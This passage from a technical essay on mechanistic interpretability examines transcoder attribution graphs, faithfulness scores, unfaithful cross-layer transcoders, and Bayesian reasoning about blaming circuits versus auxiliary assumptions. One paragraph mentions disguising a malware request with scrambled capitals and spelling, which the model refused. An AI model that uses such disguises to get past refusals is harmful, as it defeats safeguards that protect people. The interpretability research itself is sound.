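1. Replace the output of every MLP block with the transcoder's prediction. This gives the replacement model. For the research model, its top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80% confidence.
2. Run the original model on the chosen prompt and copy its attention patterns and normalisation factors into the replacement model, where they stay fixed.
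3. Add an error node at each layer and token position to supply the difference between the block's true output and the prediction. The result, the local replacement model, matches the original exactly, but only on this prompt.
4. Draw the edges. With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. A feature with strength 2 and a connection of weight 0.3 contributes 0.6. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.
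5. Prune the graph. Keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 edges.

Researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand. For example, the research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, features for the word "Digital" promote features for saying "D", and features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for "A" and "G".

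Even a transcoder that always predicted zero would pass the test of exact agreement, because the error nodes would carry the whole output of every MLP block. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states that the error nodes "absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture".

### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both use the absolute values of the edges, rescaled so that the edges into each node sum to 1.

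- Completeness is the share of input edges that come from tokens or features rather than error nodes. Each edge counts in proportion to its target's influence on the output.
- Replacement is the share of paths to the output that start at a token rather than an error node. Each path counts in proportion to its strength, which is the product of its edges.

Suppose a graph has three nodes, a token T, a feature F and an error node E, which lead to one output.

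| Target | Share from T | Share from F | Share from E |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.6 | – | 0.4 |
| Output | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

F's influence on the output is 0.8, and the output itself counts as 1. So:

completeness = (0.8 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 + 1) = 0.71

Three paths lead to the output. The path from T through F has strength 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, the path from E through F has 0.32, and the direct path from E has 0.20. The replacement score is 0.48, which is lower than completeness because the replacement score counts only paths that start at a token.

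On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the research model's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder. With per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Path length may account for most of the difference in replacement scores. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If 80% of the input at every step came from tokens or features, the share of 2.3-step paths that avoid error nodes would be 0.80 to the power 2.3, or 0.60. For the per-layer transcoders, the share would be 0.78 to the power 3.7, or 0.40. Both results are close to the measured replacement scores. Shorter paths are an improvement only if the model takes them, and neither score measures whether it does.

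### Testing a graph on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening in the original model. They change the strength of a group of features, often to the negative of its normal value, and calculate the resulting MLP outputs. They write those outputs into a range of layers in the original model, keep its attention patterns fixed, and measure how later features and the model's output change.

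The graph for Haiku's answer to "36+59=" has one route for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" should therefore change the last digit and leave the size mostly intact. Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. If the model does add the remaining digit to itself, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. The second result counts against that idea but not against the separate routes, since the tens digit was right both times.

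When an intervention fails, the graph may be wrong, but an auxiliary assumption could also be at fault, such as the assumption that the intervention was strong enough. In the "DAG" example, the graph gave a role to the feature for saying "A" as the second letter, but reversing that feature had only a minor effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the "A" group contained only this feature, compared with six in the group for saying "D", and that it acted on the output indirectly. If the intervention was too weak, a stronger one should have an effect, and they saw one at five times the strength. However, a strong enough push in many directions might change the output, so pushing an unrelated feature equally hard would be a useful control.

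The choice of layers could also make a prediction fail. Writing precomputed outputs into a range of layers overwrites any knock-on effects within that range, so a range that is too wide can hide a real effect. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges and use the one with the largest effect, which makes a graph more likely to pass the test. Other parts of the model may also compensate for the change (self-repair), or the chosen features may capture only part of the mechanism.

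Some predictions are almost certain to succeed because, with attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next feature is nearly the same calculation in the graph and in the experiment. If the graph shows that feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The informative result is therefore the effect on C.

They also ran two broader checks. In the first, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs implied. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.72. The graphs are therefore informative about which features affect which, though some of this agreement comes from the nearly guaranteed direct effects.

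In the second check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original and compared the results. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. When the cosine is 0.8, the error can't be lower than 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, so most of the disagreement there was in direction rather than size. The disagreement grew over later layers, and the sizes eventually diverged drastically. They suspect the frozen normalisation, because only the original model can rescale its activations after a change. Freezing normalisation in both models would test this.

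Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better, but the direction of their changes matched that of the original model's changes slightly less well. A lower reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that a transcoder uses the model's mechanism. This comparison also can't reveal errors from freezing attention, because both models had frozen attention patterns.

### Prompts that the graphs don't explain

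Ameisen and colleagues describe several prompts on which their method fails. In one, a user asks Haiku to write malware, scrambling the capitals and spelling to disguise the request. Haiku refuses, and the graph contains features related to refusal, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace the refusal back to what triggered it. Ameisen and colleagues blame the transcoder, which probably does badly on text so unlike what it usually receives. If they are right, a transcoder trained on more scrambled text would replace many of the error nodes with features.

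The graphs also miss part of how induction works. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to the word that followed the first "Aunt". The dictionary isn't to blame for this gap, because a graph with no error nodes would have it too.

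The same thing happens when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that activates on text after "(b)", but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues have good evidence that attention is responsible, because freezing the attention patterns fixes the answer. They also found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and activating them on option C made Haiku answer "C". They don't know which heads use these features, or whether any use them directly.

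To explain attention, a graph would have to include pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to. Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token, so two tokens could have about 55,000 pairs. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since extended the attribution graph approach in "Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention".

The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found these suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph for a Jordan prompt alone would not have shown them.

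### When the transcoder skips a step

In the per-layer transcoder graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", "Copenhagen" features activate each other in a chain and then activate a "Denmark" feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforce each other. The cross-layer transcoder reduces the repeated "Copenhagen" features to a few in layer 1, and the reinforcement disappears from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also has this reinforcement, the cross-layer graph misrepresents its mechanism. The error nodes wouldn't reveal the problem, because a transcoder can predict the right outputs through a different mechanism.

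*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a forum post with a version at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this in a network whose mechanism is known. Its inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are each 1 or −1, and it checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Four neurons in the first layer detect the possible differences:

ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1), ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

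ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. One neuron in the second layer adds the four first-layer outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU again, which gives 1 if the two inputs in each pair differ and 0 otherwise. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs with no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders recovered the two steps of the original computation.

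The completeness and replacement scores would both be perfect here, since there is no error. A commenter suggested comparing the network and the transcoder on other inputs instead. For example, if *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and *c* = *d* = 1, the network's first layer gives 2, 0, 0 and 0, and its second layer gives 1. This output wrongly indicates that both pairs differ, even though *c* and *d* are equal. A lookup table built for the usual inputs would make the same mistake only by chance.

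The post attributes the problem to the training objective, which penalises each active feature according to the combined length of its output weights. If a feature writes with length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is √4, or 2. Four separate features that each write to one layer with length 1 have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore smaller when an early feature writes a later layer's output directly than when the transcoder uses another feature in that later layer. The post proposes measuring the length for each layer separately and adding the results, which would remove this difference.

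Another commenter had tried this change on Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. This counts against the post's explanation, though the experiment was informal. The penalty also levels off at high values, so one feature with long output weights could still incur a smaller penalty than several with short ones.

The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. But cross-layer transcoders are supposed to merge repeated features into a single early one, so they should show some imbalance even if they skipped nothing.

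The choice between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can change how an attribution graph explains a prediction. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With per-layer transcoders, the graph includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to these features and suggests that the model simply looks up the memorised text.

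The intervention supports the claim that the verb features affect the original model's output. But the post concedes that the cross-layer graph could still be right about how the model completes the licence. To test this, it recommends blocking what a later layer receives from an earlier one. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce the same feature, and fail if the later layer needs an intermediate result from the earlier one. This test applies equally to Copenhagen and Denmark and doesn't depend on either transcoder being right.

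Per-layer transcoders aren't a reliable standard either. Using another toy problem with absolute values and repeated data, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that transcoders "can and do mechanistically diverge" from the model.

### Replications and other ways to score the replacement

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released code for building these graphs on public models. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* concludes that cross-layer transcoders can find interesting structure with limited human guidance, but may represent and divide up mechanisms differently. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with transcoders that explain 70–80% of the variance. These scores are higher than those for the "Examiner interviews" prompt, but the models and prompts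 differ. They show that other people can build graphs with few gaps, but not that the graphs describe the right mechanism.

Completeness and replacement scores also don't simply follow reconstruction quality. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares three kinds of dictionary on 300 conversations. The one that scored highest on both measures had a slightly larger error per token than a standard sparse autoencoder (0.167 against 0.162).

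A stricter test removes the error nodes and runs the replacement model on its own. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this for an image generator by replacing all 32 of its MLP blocks at once, because small errors in each block can add up to a very different picture. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", also favours testing the whole replacement. It says the replacement score measures reconstruction, despite its name, and that a good replacement model should explain the behaviour on its own and respond to changes as the original does. By that standard, the 50% match between the research model and its uncorrected replacement is more informative than the exact match after correction.

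## How researchers divide the blame, and what probability theory says about it

When a result goes against a circuit claim, or supports it suspiciously well, researchers sometimes blame the claim and sometimes the test. The table compares eight such results.

| Result | What researchers blamed | Evidence for that | Did anyone test the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The indirect-object circuit's score moves from 87% to about 150% under another ablation | Disputed: the circuit's connections or the ablation | The claim was about connections, but replacement values also do damage of their own | Partly. Researchers measured that damage without assuming a circuit |
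| GPT-2 small gives the right name without its name movers | The circuit hypothesis | Other heads took over the copying | Yes. Those heads sometimes move names in the intact model |
| The usual account of induction heads recovers 35% of their contribution | The circuit hypothesis | Separate scores traced most of the failure to the query | Weakly. Most amendments were bound to raise the score |
| The indirect-object circuit succeeds on sentences where its algorithm should fail | The circuit's boundary | Heads attend differently in the circuit and the full model | Yes. Restoring the missing connections lowered the circuit's score |
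| A patch to an MLP block moves GPT-2 small towards the wrong name | The patching method | Most of the effect came with a part of the direction that can't affect the output | Yes, with random weights, though developers of the method reject the diagnosis |
| Autoencoder reconstructions do more damage than random changes | The random baseline | Real activations vary mostly along certain directions | Yes. The gap shrank with a more realistic baseline |
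| The agreement circuit fails without its error nodes | Dictionaries that miss unfinished features | The errors stop mattering once later features have formed | No. The crosscoder needed for the test didn't train properly |
| Reversing the "A" feature barely changes the answer "DAG" | An intervention that was too weak | The group had one feature, against six for "D" | Partly. Five times the strength worked, but without a control |

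Researchers blamed the circuit hypothesis for three of these results and something else in the test for four, so they don't always protect the hypothesis. None of these results alone showed what was at fault. Researchers tested the best-supported explanations with experiments that would probably have come out differently if the explanations had been wrong, such as restoring the connections from the second "Mary". The weaker explanations rest on changes that might well have worked even if the explanations were wrong, such as giving the induction heads more of the real text or changing a feature's activation by a larger amount.

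The table can't show how often researchers put the blame in the right place. We know about most of these cases because somebody published a follow-up, and a failed test that researchers explained away in a sentence would be missing. Also, half of the rows concern a single task in GPT-2 small.

### Whether papers state their assumptions

Researchers can blame a failed prediction on an assumption only if they have noticed it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state their identification assumptions, a term from econometrics for conditions that must hold for the data to support a particular causal conclusion. Many of the auxiliary assumptions in a circuit test are of this kind, such as the assumption that a patch doesn't activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

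They picked ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing (training a simple classifier to read information from activations). None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them in passing. Five papers treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separately stating what else had to be true. Three more did this in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept the score and the assumptions separate.

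Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Neither coder found a section on identification assumptions in any of them. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a validation score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the coders.

These figures are weak evidence. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and say that the sample can't show how common the problem is. Only one person coded those papers. For the 30 papers, the coders saw only the title, abstract, venue, year and type of research. An abstract would hardly ever reveal whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so finding no sign of one in 30 abstracts adds almost nothing to finding none in the ten papers.

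The coders also disagreed a lot. They gave the same answer on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions 57% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For the use of validation scores, kappa was 0.43. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement over disclosure strengthens their case, because clear statements would have been easy to recognise. But vague coding rules would have produced the same disagreement.

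A paper can also test an assumption without giving it a heading. Lin and Liu mark Wang and colleagues' "Interpretability in the Wild" as having no test that could have falsified its assumptions. But the paper's completeness test, which the circuit partly failed, checked one of the three assumptions that Lin and Liu say the paper should have listed.

Joshi and colleagues ran a related pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They compared what each claim's method can establish with what its wording suggests, and found that about half of the claims could be read as going further than the evidence. That share depends on how they interpret common verbs. For instance, they count "encodes" as a word that can imply more than an ablation shows, although some researchers may use it only by convention. They attribute the gap to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings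 are unreliable.

Lin and Liu propose that a paper making a causal claim say so in its abstract and name the strategy that supports the claim. The main text would number the assumptions, give reasons for believing each one, and discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed. For each core assumption, the paper would include a test, an analysis of what changes if the assumption is false, or a statement of what evidence would count against it. This proposal doesn't depend on Lin and Liu's counts. They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look out for it.

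A list like this would be most useful after a failed prediction. If the bracket researcher wrote down A1 to A4 before her test, readers could see whether she later blamed one of them or came up with a fifth. They couldn't judge from the list alone how much blame each assumption deserves, because that also depends on how likely each was to be false.

### The bracket circuit with probabilities

Bayesian philosophers of science treat probabilities as degrees of belief and use Bayes' theorem to update them when new evidence arrives. Let H be the bracket circuit claim, A the assumption that the ablation removes only what it should, and F the failed prediction. P(F | H) is the probability of failure if H is true. The theorem gives the probability of H after the failure:

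P(H | F) = P(H) × P(F | H) ÷ [P(H) × P(F | H) + P(not H) × P(F | not H)]

A correct circuit can fail either with a sound ablation or with a faulty one, so P(F | H) is an average over the two:

P(F | H) = P(A) × P(F | H and A) + P(not A) × P(F | H and not A)

P(F | not H) is calculated the same way. Both calculations use the same P(A), which assumes that H and A are independent.

Suppose the researcher gives H, the hypothesis that the circuit is right, a probability of 0.6. If the ablation is sound (A), the test has a 0.05 chance of failing when H is true and a 0.9 chance when H is false. If the ablation is faulty, the chance is 0.5 whether or not H is true. The table shows her probabilities before and after a failure, first if she is fairly sure the ablation is sound and then if she has no idea whether it is.

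| | Chance of failure | Before (A at 0.9) | After | Before (A at 0.5) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and A true | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Only H true | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Only A true | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Neither true | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| **H in total** | | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| **A in total** | | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

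If the probability of A is 0.9, a correct circuit fails the test with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095, and a wrong one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Failure is about nine times as likely if the circuit is wrong, so the probability of H falls to 0.14. If the probability of A is 0.5, the two failure probabilities are 0.275 and 0.70. Failure is then only about two and a half times as likely if the circuit is wrong, and the probability of H falls only to 0.37. The same failed test counts much more against the circuit if she has already checked the ablation.

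Passing the test also raises the probability of H more when A is more probable, to 0.91 with A at 0.9 but only to 0.78 with A at 0.5. A researcher who checks her ablation therefore exposes her circuit to a harsher test, but she also gets stronger evidence for it if it passes.

She would get the same result from the theorem if she checked the ablation afterwards. If she starts with A at 0.5, sees the failure, and then finds evidence that would have raised A to 0.9, H drops from 0.37 to the same 0.14. The order matters in practice because people who check their methods only after a disappointing result will find the faults that make their circuits look worse and miss the ones that make them look better.

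The example also assumes only one auxiliary, but the bracket test had four. If each has an independent 0.9 chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 0.66. With that figure for A and the rest of the example unchanged, a failed prediction lowers the probability of H to 0.29. Several assumptions that each look fairly safe can together protect the circuit from quite a lot of the blame.

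### What the rival hypotheses predict

In the bracket example, the failure hardly lowers a well-checked A. The philosopher Jon Dorling studied a case from astronomy in which nearly all the blame went to the auxiliary. Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated from Newton's theory that the Moon should gradually speed up, and his figure matched the observations. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected figure no longer matched. Astronomers had seen the match as a triumph for Newton's theory, yet they were only slightly embarrassed by the mismatch. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

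Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that this was rational. He works with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. With T for Newton's theory and A for the assumption about friction, his result is:

new odds on T = old odds on T ÷ (1 + *r* × old odds on A)

Here *r* is the share of belief in T's rivals that goes to theories that would predict the Moon's observed behaviour even if friction were negligible. Dorling estimates it at 1 in 50, because most serious rivals had as much trouble explaining that behaviour as Newton's theory did. He starts with a probability of 0.9 for T (odds of 9) and 0.6 for A (odds of 1.5). The new odds on T are 9 ÷ 1.03, or 8.7, so the probability of T falls only to 0.897, while that of A falls to 0.003.

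A took the blame because T's rivals can't explain the observation either, not because A started out less probable. When Dorling swaps the starting values, so that T is at 0.6 and A at 0.9, T still falls only to 0.56 while A drops to 0.07. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall. According to Dorling, most rival theories would have predicted the rise that happened, so Marx's followers couldn't reasonably put the blame elsewhere.

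Circuit tests usually resemble Dorling's Marx example. If the bracket circuit is wrong and some other set of heads performs the task, then ablating that other set should ruin the model's performance. Nearly every rival hypothesis therefore predicts the failure, which is why its probability in the example is 0.9 when only A is true. A circuit researcher who blames the ablation can't cite the astronomers as a precedent unless the rivals also fail to predict the result.

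She can find out whether they are by testing them. Suppose she runs all the plausible rival circuits on the same prompts and they all score low. If the ablation and dictionary were sound, one of the circuits should have passed, so this result would be surprising whether or not H is true. If its probability is 0.05 in both cases, with A at 0.9 and everything else as before, H stays at 0.6 and A falls to 0.47. The autoencoders that broke down beyond 128 tokens could have produced a result like this, because they would have lowered the score of any circuit built from their features.

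### Where the probabilities come from

In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996), the philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects Dorling's solution as a homework problem, in which someone who already knows which hypothesis was blamed looks for probabilities that give that result. Scientists who assigned the same probabilities the other way round would have blamed Newton's theory, and we can't use the theorem to decide which group was right. Mayo thinks Dorling's solution only replaces Duhem's question of which hypothesis is at fault with the question of which probabilities are correct. She also doubts that anyone can justify the 0.9 for Newton's theory, since it leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives, including those nobody has thought of.

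Dorling's swapped example weakens the point about reversal, because exchanging the two starting probabilities wasn't enough to shift the blame to the theory. Mayo's reversal also exchanges the judgements about what each alternative would explain, which is a disagreement about physics that scientists can investigate. But Mayo is right that the calculation doesn't support the figure of 1 in 50, which Dorling estimated from how he thought a typical scientist of the time would have distributed their belief.

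Mayo proposes testing the auxiliary separately instead. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo (1997) writes that scientists don't accept an explanation of an anomaly until it has "positive evidence in its own right". To blame A, a researcher needs a reliable test showing that A is false, however confident she is in H. Without such a test, she may have to say that she doesn't yet know what went wrong, even though she could still use Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable it is that A is false.

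In the bracket example, the two approaches can give very different answers. Suppose the researcher is very attached to her circuit and gives H a probability of 0.95, but gives A only 0.5 because she has never checked the ablation. After the prediction fails, H falls only to 0.88, while A falls to 0.16. She would now be fairly sure that her ablation is faulty, although her only reason is that she believed in her circuit. Li and Janson's case against the older ablations rested partly on similar confidence in the hand-built circuit. Mayo would not accept such confidence as grounds for blaming the ablation. For a published claim, her rule seems better, because readers may not share the researcher's confidence.

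The probability of H is the hardest number to defend, and it makes a large difference:

| H before the test | After failure, A at 0.9 | After failure, A at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

A researcher can avoid the problem by reporting how many times more likely the failure is if the circuit is wrong than if it is right. This ratio is about nine when A has a probability of 0.9. Readers can then apply it to whatever probability they gave H.

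Circuit researchers can estimate the remaining numbers better than Dorling could, because they can repeat their experiments exactly. To estimate the 0.05, they could test correct circuits in networks with a known program and count how often they fail, though the result may not carry over to a trained model. To estimate the 0.9, they could test wrong circuits, but the result depends on which ones they choose. A random set of heads will nearly always fail, while a circuit that is right except for two heads might well pass. If most of the plausible rivals are near misses like this, the chance of failure might be only 0.4. The probability of H would then fall to 0.26 instead of 0.14.

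The effect of a faulty ablation is also hard to estimate. The 0.5 in the example is little more than a guess, and real faults usually bias the result in one direction. Some remove too much and make every circuit fail, while others leave information in place and let wrong circuits pass. If the chance of failure under a faulty ablation can be anything from 0.1 to 1, the final probability of H ranges from 0.18 to 0.45 when the probability of A is 0.5, but only from 0.09 to 0.19 when it is 0.9. Checking the ablation therefore also makes the result less sensitive to her guess.

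### When the circuit and the auxiliary depend on each other

Dorling assumed the theory and the auxiliary were independent, which is plausible for gravitation and tidal friction. He thought a careful definition of the auxiliary could make this true in all the realistic cases he had looked at. Independence is less plausible for a circuit built from sparse autoencoder features. If the autoencoder's dictionary is bad, the features that suggested the circuit are probably misleading, and H is more likely to be false.

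Suppose A is now the assumption that the dictionary is good, with probability 0.7 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. If the probability of H is 0.6, the overall probability of A is still 0.5. A failed test lowers the probability of H to 0.32, compared with 0.37 if A and H were independent, so the dependence makes little difference to the test itself.

The dependence between H and A matters more to the value of checking the dictionary. If H and A are independent, learning for certain that the dictionary is good leaves the probability of H at 0.6, and a failed test then lowers it to 0.08. If they are related in the way just described, learning this raises the probability of H to 0.84 before the test, and a failure then lowers it to 0.23. The failure is equally strong evidence against H in both cases, but in the second the check has already supported H, so a researcher who treats the check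 as neutral would end up too pessimistic about her circuit.

The calculation fails when changing the auxiliary also changes H, as happens when a researcher tests the indirect-object circuit by ablating with zeros instead of ABC averages. The claim tested with zeros is broader and includes the other, so it can't be more probable. A researcher who gives "the circuit" a single probability of 0.6 and then updates it on results from both ablations is treating two claims as one. She needs a separate probability for each, and a low score with zeros should lower only the probability of the broader claim, unless the score is also evidence about how the model chooses between names.

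## Whether the auxiliary assumptions can be tested on their own

A failed prediction counts much more against the bracket circuit if the researcher has already checked her ablation. But the check is also an experiment, with its own assumptions. It helps only if those assumptions are easier to believe than the one she is checking and don't include the circuit claim itself.

Some auxiliary assumptions, such as that the code has no bugs, can be checked while assuming very little else. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of code that copies the outputs of attention heads at the last word of one prompt into a run on another. If the code copies no heads, the model should give its normal output for the prompt it is running on. If the code copies every head, the model should give its output for the other prompt, because both prompts end in the same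 word and earlier words can affect the last position only through attention heads. Both predictions held to about 13 decimal places. They should hold whichever heads do the task, so the check doesn't depend on a claim about the circuit.

### Networks with known circuits

If a method fails on a network whose circuit is already known, the circuit claim can't be to blame. Compiled transformers have known circuits, but Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *InterpBench* that they are unlike trained transformers, because most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features share a dimension.

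Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. One follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit, and the other 85 follow short programs. The training works like this:

1. Pair each step of the program with a part of the network, such as an attention head.
2. Run the program and the network on two inputs. In both, replace the value of one step with its value from the other input, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.
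3. Replace the activation of an unpaired part in the same way, and penalise the network if the output is no longer the right answer for the original input.

Earlier researchers had used only the first two steps. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained that way could pass every test on the paired parts even when unpaired parts also affected the output.

They then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC clearly beat the version of subnetwork probing that searches over nodes, a result an earlier comparison had left uncertain. A method that estimates effects from gradients did poorly with a single gradient but well when it averaged gradients over several points. The benchmark therefore gives a reason, independent of any claim about verb agreement, to trust the similar averaging that Marks and colleagues used to find their verb-agreement circuit.

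These results matter for real models only if the methods behave similarly there. For 11 tasks, Gupta and colleagues also trained ordinary networks, without imposing a circuit. They ablated the nodes that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and compared the changes in accuracy. On this measure, the benchmark networks resembled the ordinary ones more closely than the compiled ones did. But each benchmark network performs only one task, so it has too few features to pack several into the same dimensions. Gupta and colleagues therefore left out sparse autoencoders, and the benchmark can't help a researcher who doubts her autoencoder's dictionary. Liu and Chen planted their pathways in much larger language models, but natural faults may not resemble planted ones.

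### Comparing a circuit with chance

A null control applies a test to something that should fail it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) used random circuits and random edges as controls for six published circuits. Two are in compiled transformers. The other four handle induction, Python documentation, indirect objects, and date ranges that must end in a later year ("greater-than").

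Shi and colleagues proposed three demanding tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to its original score.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

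| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass by design | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Main text and appendix disagree |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The four discovered circuits outscored the full model on only 3% to 24% of prompts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of the edges in the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

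The discovered circuits still did far better than chance. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. A critic therefore can't dismiss their scores by saying that almost any set of edges would pass.

The induction circuit passed the independence test, but this is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. A circuit passes if the test finds no significant relation between the two scores, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the test misses a real one. The measured dependence was 0.001 for the induction, indirect-object and documentation circuits, yet the last two failed. The induction circuit was tested on only 40 texts, which may have been too few to detect a relation.

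Random circuits can show whether the choice of parts matters. A researcher can test whether the result depends on what the model has learned by applying her method to random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did with one MLP block.

This control gives a meaningless faithfulness score when the whole language model is untrained. Such a model can't do the task, so it scores about the same with and without ablation, and the denominator of the faithfulness formula is close to zero. The control works better for methods that fit something to the activations, such as a dictionary or an alignment map, or when only one block is random and the rest of the model is trained. Even then, random weights may produce activations of an unusual size, which could make a method fail for reasons unrelated to learning. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer instead would keep their sizes and destroy most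 of what the layer has learned.

### Varying several assumptions together

Shi and colleagues used zero ablation for the compiled and induction circuits, which did best, and values from another prompt for the other three. The compiled and induction circuits might have done best because they are better circuits, or because zero ablation made the tests easier to pass.

In a separate test on the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, Shi and colleagues used both kinds of ablation to compare removing the circuit with removing random circuits of increasing size. With zeros, removing larger random circuits did more damage, as expected. With values from another prompt, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the proposed circuit. The choice of ablation affects such comparisons, but finding out how much it contributed to the original pattern would require running all six circuits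 under both kinds.

A crossed design tests every combination of the choices in question. Suppose the bracket researcher suspects both her dictionary and her replacement values. She trains a second dictionary and tests the circuit with each one. In both cases she ablates once with averages over many bracket prompts and once with values from a single prompt. Both replacements are meant to remove only the type of bracket, so the claim stays the same. Here are invented faithfulness scores:

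| | Averages | Values from one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First dictionary | 30% | 35% |
| Second dictionary | 80% | 85% |

Changing the dictionary adds 50 percentage points under either ablation, while changing the ablation adds only 5 with either dictionary. The first dictionary is the likely culprit. But the scores might have come out like this instead:

| | Averages | Values from one prompt |
|---|---|---|
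| First dictionary | 30% | 35% |
| Second dictionary | 33% | 85% |

Now the new dictionary alone adds 3 points and the new ablation alone adds 5, but together they add 55. The remaining 47 points (85 − 33 − 35 + 30) are an interaction, which appears only when she changes both, because either fault was enough to ruin the test. If she had changed each one separately, returning to the original setup in between, she would have concluded that both assumptions were sound and wrongly blamed her circuit.

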